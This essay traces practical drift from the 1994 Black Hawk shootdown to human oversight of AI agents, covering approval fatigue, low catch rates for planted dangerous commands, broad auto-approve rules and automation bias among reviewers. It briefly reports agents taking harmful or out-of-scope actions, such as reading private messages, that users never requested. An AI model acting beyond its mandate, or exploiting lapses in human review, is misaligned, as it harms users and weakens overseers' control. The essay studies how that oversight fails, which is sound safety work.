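| Entry order | No coalition aircraft enters until fighters have searched the zone | The helicopters had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but the fighter pilots did not know about it |
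| Flight schedule | A daily order lists each aircraft's flying times | For the helicopters it gave no times, only "as required" |
| Identification code | Aircraft switch to a separate code inside the zone | Black Hawk pilots routinely kept the outside code, and nobody corrected them |
| Radio frequency | Aircraft switch to the zone's own frequency | The helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone |
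| AWACS control | At the border, the route controller hands each aircraft over to the zone controller | The route controller normally kept the helicopters |
| Visual identification | Pilots establish what an aircraft is before firing | The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds and the wingman for two to three |
| Reporting | Pilots report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who can stop an attack | The F-15 pilots spoke only to the controllers |

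Most of these departures had an ordinary reason. The helicopters' missions changed from day to day, so the Army could not supply flying times in advance. It wrote daily updates, but they came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for getting them to the Air Force staff. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The F-15 pilots lacked this information although nobody was hiding it, as with the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

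The AWACS controllers' habit probably began as a way to save effort. The helicopters usually flew only a few miles into the zone and soon left, so a proper handover meant transferring them twice. Because of this habit, the zone controller responsible for the F-15s did not know on April 14 that the helicopters were there.

Other people on the AWACS might have caught the mistake, but the crew were working together for the first time that day. They had done one of the two simulator sessions required before deployment. Some members missed that session, its maps were out of date, and its list of friendly aircraft left out Black Hawks. Commanders knew that practice over Iraq differed from training at home, so they had put experienced instructors on board to explain the differences. One instructor was on a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

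Even if the helicopters had changed frequency, the two crews could not have spoken to each other, because the F-15s had new radios that resisted jamming and the helicopters did not. Fighter pilots could switch this feature off to talk to older radios, and their orders told them to do so for several types of aircraft, but the list left out Black Hawks. The task force's commander testified that his staff had told him the helicopters' use of the other frequency was a safety measure. Helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the accident.

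Drift does not explain every row of the table. The exception to the entry order was an approved change that somebody failed to pass on, and the radios had never been compatible. Leveson and colleagues also report that nobody had written any procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so the controllers were adapting the rules for airplanes. The F-15 pilots who made the visual check had little training in recognizing Army helicopters, and the photographs they had studied showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks.

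The wrong identification code is the clearest example of drift, but it may have made no difference. The president of the Air Force's investigation board concluded that the F-15s received no reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO rejected this conclusion because a later Air Force analysis showed that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. Nobody has established why they did not. An investigator who finds that people had stopped following a rule still has to show that following it would have changed the result.

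### Snook's four states

Snook explains how such departures can accumulate for years and then kill people within minutes. He distinguishes four states by combining coupling, which can be tight or loose, with what he calls the logic of action, or how people decide what to do. This logic can be rule-based, meaning that people follow procedures written for the whole organization, or task-based, meaning that they do what works for the job in front of them.

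| | Rule-based action | Task-based action |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Designed | Failed |
| Loose coupling | Engineered | Applied |

An operation starts in the designed state, which exists mainly on paper. Planners cannot know which units will interfere with each other, so they write rules for the worst case, in which all of them do. The task force over Iraq issued its operations plan in July 1991, and its airspace order specified when crews could enter the zone and how they had to identify themselves. These rules made sense for fighters and helicopters that might meet at any moment.

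In the engineered state, people follow the rules but find that their daily work depends little on what other units do. The Black Hawks flew low and mostly stayed near Zakhu, while the F-15s flew high and rarely encountered Army helicopters. For a crew on a short trip across the border, many of the precautions had no visible purpose.

The operation then moves into the applied state, in which each unit replaces the general rules with habits that suit its own task, a process called practical drift. Snook regards the applied state as the most stable of the four, because the habits work and nothing in a unit's own experience shows that they conflict with another unit's. By April 1994, Provide Comfort had flown for about three years without an accident.

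The failed state begins when events suddenly make the units depend on each other while each is still working in its own way. On April 14, the helicopters went much deeper into the zone than usual, just as two F-15 fighters arrived to look for hostile aircraft. Once the F-15s entered the zone, the crews had only minutes to discover that they were following different rules.

Each unit had departed from the rules but assumed that the others still followed them. The units might have coped with this if each had known how the others really worked. The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone before them, because under the entry order they were to go in first. The officer serving as Airborne Command Element heard the pilots discussing the intercept but expected them to ask for guidance before attacking, as their orders required. He testified that he had no idea they would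 act so quickly. Even within the pair of F-15s, the lead pilot asked for independent confirmation and accepted a vague answer as confirmation, much as a nurse may rely on a colleague's check.

An accident usually brings new rules, which can start the cycle again. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders changed the rules of engagement, added helicopter flight times to the daily order and defined the AWACS crew's duties more precisely. Hundreds of other corrective actions followed. Each was probably reasonable, but a crew that goes another three years without a dangerous encounter may come to see the new rules as excessive too.

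The theory makes an important point about evidence. While units are loosely coupled, a good safety record says little about what will happen when they meet. Suppose that on any given day there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of helicopters and fighters meeting in a way that their habits could not handle. The chance of getting through three years without such a meeting would be

0.999¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. During those years, every unit would have had daily proof that its own habits worked.

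However, drift in the applied state was not quite as harmless as the theory suggests. Whenever a fighter locked its radar onto a Black Hawk in 1993, the two units were briefly tightly coupled, and the helicopter pilots noticed and complained. The matrix also gives no way to measure coupling, so a commander could not have used it to work out how close the operation was to the failed state. It is most useful for prompting people to ask which units seldom meet but could suddenly depend on each other, and whether any of them has checked how the others now work.

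### Missing control and feedback

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues focus more on what should have kept practice within safe limits. In their model, every level of an organization must enforce safety constraints on the level below and get feedback on whether those constraints still hold. Accidents happen when the control or the feedback is inadequate.

The main controls on the pilots were the rules of engagement, which planners had written to slow down any confrontation. Briefings had simplified these rules, and some pilots no longer knew what they had to consider before firing. A policy of minimal radio traffic also made pilots reluctant to clear up an ambiguous answer such as "Tally two".

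Responsibilities on the AWACS overlapped. After the accident, the surveillance section said that it covered only the area south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge. The controllers thought that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft wherever they were. At one point the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the drifting helicopter symbol. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

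The task force's commander received feedback, but it misled him. He often flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS was following them properly. He also flew F-16s, and because he saw the helicopters' schedule at the F-16 squadron's briefings, he assumed that every squadron received it. The head of that squadron had gone out of his way to get the schedule because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron never flew that low on its missions and had not asked for it. A formal audit would have revealed the difference, but no one conducted one.

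The commander had also noticed that nobody on his staff flew F-15s, and he asked the 17th Air Force several times for an experienced F-15 pilot. The 17th Air Force's commander replied that he could not spare one, but the task force got one after the shootdown.

Leveson and colleagues add a cause that practical drift leaves out. In what they call asynchronous evolution, one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not. When the operation's mission changed in September 1991, a reorganization abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army's coordination center and the air staff. Nobody created a replacement or updated the operations plan. The reorganization was an open decision by headquarters, not a shortcut that had spread among crews, but it separated the units just as effectively.

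The two accounts conflict on why the zone controller did not know about the helicopters. Snook points to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the route and zone controllers that day. Leveson and colleagues reply that the route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. They concede that the controllers might have talked more about the traffic if they had sat together, but say this would not necessarily have helped. Their explanation is more convincing because it fits the days when the terminal worked. It also relies more on drift than Snook's, since it points to a long-standing habit rather than a chance equipment fault.

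The accounts are compatible on most other points. Snook explains why each unit's habits seemed reasonable to its members, and Leveson and colleagues explain why nobody above the units found out. The difference matters mainly for when the danger began. Snook argues that the applied state becomes dangerous when the units become more tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that the operation was already unsafe during its accident-free years, because no one was checking how far local adaptations had gone.

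### Drift or indiscipline

In *Fratricide*, Owskey (1996), an Air Force officer studying at the Army War College, instead blames commanders for not making people follow the rules. He argues that the operation had the correct doctrine, rules approved at the highest level and the best technology in the world. He attributes friendly fire in general to "undisciplined aggressiveness".

GAO found evidence for part of this. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft, and the Airborne Command Element told them to stop because the aircraft was outside the zone and might be bait. The pilots ignored him at first. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final and that crews must follow the airspace order.

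Officials also described an intense rivalry between the F-15 and F-16 pilots. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force's commander thought this was partly why the F-15 pilots hurried, since calling the chain of command would have slowed them down and they would probably have lost the kill. They had no military reason to hurry. According to the mission director, the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refueled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone.

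This is hard to explain as drift alone. The Black Hawk pilots used the wrong code because nobody had told them otherwise, but commanders had repeated the reporting rule to the F-15 detachment at a meeting only days earlier. The investigation board's legal adviser said that contacting the Airborne Command Element "may not have been common practice" by then. That sounds like drift, but the reminder should have interrupted it. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, had attended the meeting. GAO also thought it was difficult to say whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome, since the officer in that role was already listening.

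Indiscipline explains the F-15 pilots' haste, but not why they thought the helicopters were hostile or why the AWACS crew failed to correct them. If the pilots had known that two Black Hawks were on their way to Irbil, their eagerness would probably have done no harm.

The military justice system had trouble dividing the responsibility. It investigated 14 officers, and only the AWACS senior director went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. The officer who examined the AWACS crew's conduct advised against charging any of them with negligent homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that they could not have foreseen. Another officer recommended dropping the charges against the wingman, because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered him. In both cases, one person's error reduced another's liability. (The Air Force later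 barred both pilots from flying duties for three years.)

### The Gettysburg and later cases

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni force they had been fighting for hours. Both aviators ejected safely. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

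Some of the findings resemble drift. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) draws on the Navy's redacted investigation report. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in the cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft. In the final five hours, the crew reset the system after five failures without reporting them, although the strike group's standing orders called for fully working systems on every ship. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the system was failing. The crew members who kept resetting it without reporting the failures may well have come to accept them as normal.

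The official account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead names too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the strike group. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a strike group official who said that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration". Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators put the most blame on the captain, whose decision to fire went against the information available to him.

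Drift does not fully explain the Gettysburg case. In Snook's theory, units start with shared rules and move away from them over a long period of loosely coupled work. But the cruiser and the carrier's air wing had worked together little, and the cruiser had returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown. Growing tolerance of equipment faults may have contributed, but the official summary does not describe a gradual process. Some of the equipment problems came from software faults that the Navy later found on other ships. The case does support Snook's point about sudden coupling, since the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

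Some commentators applied the theory before there was any evidence. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), a blog post published three days after the Red Sea shootdown, used Snook's book to suggest that the crew might have relaxed their standard checks. It also credited Snook with normalization of deviance, which is Vaughan's concept. One of its guesses, that the crew trusted their technology too much, matched what investigators later found. But the post could have made the same suggestions about almost any friendly-fire incident.

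Even less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, says in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that all six crew members ejected safely. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports from unnamed sources that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reports that neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible and that both said they were still investigating. These statements give no basis for attributing the losses to drift.

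Friendly fire can also happen when there has been little time for drift. On March 22, 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. British investigators cited the criteria the Patriot system used to classify threats, the rules for firing, the crew's training and a possible fault in the Tornado's identification equipment (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*). Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Two batteries had each mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and their matching reports made the operators more confident that they were right.

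## How people approving an AI agent's actions stop checking them

Practice over northern Iraq drifted away from the rules in about three years. People who approve an AI coding agent's actions can drift in a similar way much faster, because they make the same small decision dozens or hundreds of times a day. The software also logs each decision, so researchers can count what people do instead of reconstructing it after an accident.

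### The permission prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It runs on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the agent shows the user the proposed action and asks for permission before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands. The user can refuse, approve the action once, or allow it automatically from then on. A few harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, need no approval. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's own account can, so a careless approval can do damage.

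Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

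Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may push back more on plans than on approval prompts because a plan explains what the agent intends to do, while a prompt may show only a single line of code, which is harder to judge. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, though, because the developer may just want a different approach. People may also follow the agent on larger questions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

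### A planted command

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

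The decline fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a kind of request they see repeatedly. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both describe it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival coding tool Cursor, agree that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Unless the command's timing was randomized, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

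The overall figure may also be too low for ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, so a bad command had no consequences for them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, and several said they paid less attention to prompts in a controlled environment. In the survey that followed, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

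Harmful actions also get past approval in real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This figure is a poor guide to how often such actions get through overall, because flagged sessions are not typical and a model did the grading.

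Anthropic had an interest in these results. It used them to justify making an automated check the default in place of the prompts, and it says the check stopped 89% of the same planted commands. Anthropic staff had already told Willison that almost everyone at the company worked without manual prompts.

Two tests by outsiders found much higher catch rates. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Players made 409,000 decisions, and 7% of players approved everything.

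| Test | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's simulated day, with approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic's planted command | One per session | 13.6% |

The frequency of bad requests probably explains much of the gap, though the tests differ in many other ways and the players knew they were looking for threats. Somebody who has just refused a prompt has more reason to read the next one than somebody who has approved 50 harmless ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, and dangerous prompts may be even rarer there.

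With a catch rate this low, a clean record is weak evidence that dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose a developer has gone through 1,000 prompts without noticing a dangerous one. If the developer would catch 13.6% of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous prompts is 3/(0.136 × 1,000), or about 2.2%. At a catch rate of 5%, the bound is 6%.

### Standing permission rules

Many users have changed the approval procedure itself by adding standing rules, which are entries in a settings file that let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any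 program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off.

The security company UpGuard (2026) found similar rules among 18,470 settings files that developers had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 22.2% of the files, a rule let the agent delete files without confirmation, and in 14.5% a rule let it run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. Anthropic's percentages are higher, perhaps because its data are more recent and count users, while UpGuard counted files, each covering one project. Developers normally keep these files private, so the ones who posted them may not be typical.

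When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them without asking. The suggested rule can be very broad, because a useful rule has to cover small variations in the command. UpGuard notes that the rule then stays in the settings until somebody removes it.

When a developer working alone sets a standing rule that lets an agent run certain commands without asking, they are openly making a decision about their own computer. In a company whose policy requires a person to approve each action, the same rule is practical drift, because the policy is still in force but the agent runs commands that nobody sees. If new employees copy the rule with the team's usual settings file when they set up their computers, the team has normalized the deviation.

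Even when approval prompts are kept, people may not use them well. One group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had to approve every action. Selection may explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it.

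### Why each step makes sense

Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, and reading one properly takes 18 seconds longer than approving it unread. Careful reading then takes an extra half hour a day. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer will see one about every 100 working days, after 50 hours of extra reading. That isn't worth the time if the worst outcome is a lost afternoon, but it is well worth it if the command would have deleted a customer database. But the developer loses the half hour every day, while much of the damage from a bad command may fall on the employer or its customers.

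One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Among the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say they do, and their actual checking may well be less careful.

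A user can get from careful reading to no prompts at all in four steps.

| Step | The user's reasoning | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Skims the prompts | The last few hundred were harmless. | A good chance of noticing one that isn't |
| Clicks "don't ask again" | I always approve this command. | The chance to refuse it in a different situation |
| Adds a broad rule | Narrow rules keep missing small variations. | Any view of a whole class of actions |
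| Starts with prompts off | I approve the remaining prompts anyway. | The last chance to refuse before the agent acts |

Each step starts from the practice at the time, as it did when Alaska Airlines extended its maintenance intervals. A user who reads every prompt probably wouldn't turn them all off the next day, but one who skims the few that remain loses little by turning those off, because the earlier steps have already made them nearly useless.

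Rules that a user added weeks apart, each for a good reason, may also combine to permit something the user never considered. UpGuard warns that this matters most if the agent is influenced by hostile instructions. Like the separate habits of the helicopter and fighter crews, the rules cause no harm until an event connects them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, a risk some users accept because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have missed the danger. Because the paper covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to them.

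### Interruptions in place of approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) interprets the same habits more favorably. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a change of oversight strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* repeats this interpretation but relies on the same data.

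Some evidence supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. A late correction is also often good enough. When Anthropic analyzed actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

However, the interruption rate is weak evidence of safety checking. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. The rate could therefore rise from 5% to 9% without anyone watching more closely. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed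 by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers were exchanging one kind of oversight for another. Those who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers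 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

Anthropic's figures also don't show whether individual users change their behavior over time. The study included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and The Decoder reports the 40% level at roughly 750 sessions, so the most experienced users had averaged about five sessions a day. They may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic notes that the default setting required manual approval, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

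In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked the same 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. These reviewers judged finished code rather than single actions. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their work to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the rise. Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation fits the pattern better than justified trust alone. But they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

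## How well experts catch errors in AI judgments

An unnoticed improvement in the AI may have distorted Yu and colleagues' results. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control which of the AI's outputs are wrong. Several teams have recently run such experiments with physicians and teachers, who should know enough to recognize a wrong diagnosis or grade.

### Three reasons for missed errors

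Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A physician who sees "normal" on the screen may listen less closely to the patient's heart. Automation bias can occur the first time someone uses an AI.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to overlook things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects and missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

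The third cause is fading skill. A physician who seldom diagnoses without help may get worse at it, and then have less to compare the AI's answer with.

Skills fade over time, so skill loss is the most obvious contributor to drift. Automation bias is present from the start but may grow as people come to trust a system that is usually right. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare errors are, so it grows as the AI improves, even if reviewers try as hard as before. Suppose reviewers checked 10,000 outputs and missed the AI's errors as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools.

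| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Outputs checked for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,650 | 350 | 2 |
| 10% | 840 | 160 | 12 |
| 1% | 70 | 30 | 143 |

The better AI is still safer overall, because fewer errors get through despite the lower catch rate. But reviewers do far more work for each error they catch, which makes the review look like a waste of time. And if the AI suddenly gets worse, the people checking it will be used to finding nothing.

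### An AI that gradually fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI deteriorates. They recruited 48 people in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant used an AI's recommendations to help classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests.

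In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations themselves. Nine were correct in the first block of ten, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong. They had tested the recordings beforehand to make the four blocks about equally difficult.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where tossing a coin would have given 50%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants accepted 42% of the AI's errors there.

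Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, because people who have already formed a view should be harder to mislead. It did not help overall, and in the last block this group did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. But they abandoned some correct answers when the AI disagreed, so their final answers were correct less often than their initial ones.

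Their falling confidence may explain this. Over the session, they became less confident even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, and this decline began before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

Afterward, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18. A hospital that relied on its physicians to report such a malfunction would therefore have heard from about one in eight of them, although by the end the AI was wrong every time. (An AI that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as useful as a perfect one, provided somebody notices.)

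The setting was artificial. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, either of which might have exposed some of the errors. A real malfunction may also be less severe or come and go. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, it is unclear how much of the final drop they caused.

### Wrong advice from an AI and wrong advice from anyone

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According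 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

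Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias. Their point is sound, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. A textbook or a senior colleague might have misled a physician just as badly. To isolate automation bias, a trial has to attribute the same error once to a machine and once to a person.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and a randomly assigned label said whether the grade came from a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, making the suggestion too harsh, and for others it was 2, making it too lenient.

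| Suggested grade | Labeled as a colleague's | Labeled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points from the fair grade | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The difference was 0.20 points in the raw averages and 0.30 after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and locations. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the adjusted difference. For the lenient grade, believing that an AI had given it made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected it.

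These results support both sides to some extent. The AI label did have an effect of its own, so automation bias is more than a new name for being misled. But the teachers were also well off the fair grade when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5. Much of the problem may lie in showing a reviewer any answer at all, as it seems to when a nurse double-checks a dose that another nurse has just read out. If so, training people to be suspicious of AI would solve only part of it. (The experiment had no group without a suggested grade, so it can't show how large that part is.)

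On average, the teachers rated the AI as less competent and less fair than a human grader, but their distrust did not protect them. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent, but this does not fit easily with the low average ratings. The teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

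### When review makes a good AI worse

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants only 81%. The participants must have overruled between about 10% of the AI's correct recommendations, if they caught none of its errors, and about 21%, if they caught all of them.

Whether review improves accuracy depends on the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review helps if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil:

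*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which is the same as *e* > *s* / (*s* + *c*).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides figures for this calculation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the formula to the results.

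| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

More experienced radiologists caught many more of the AI's errors, but they overruled its correct suggestions about as often as less experienced ones did. By this calculation, even the very experienced group would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic for a real clinic, since some wrong ratings are only slightly off and would not change treatment. The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight, while a hospital may accept several needless follow-up scans to avoid one missed cancer.

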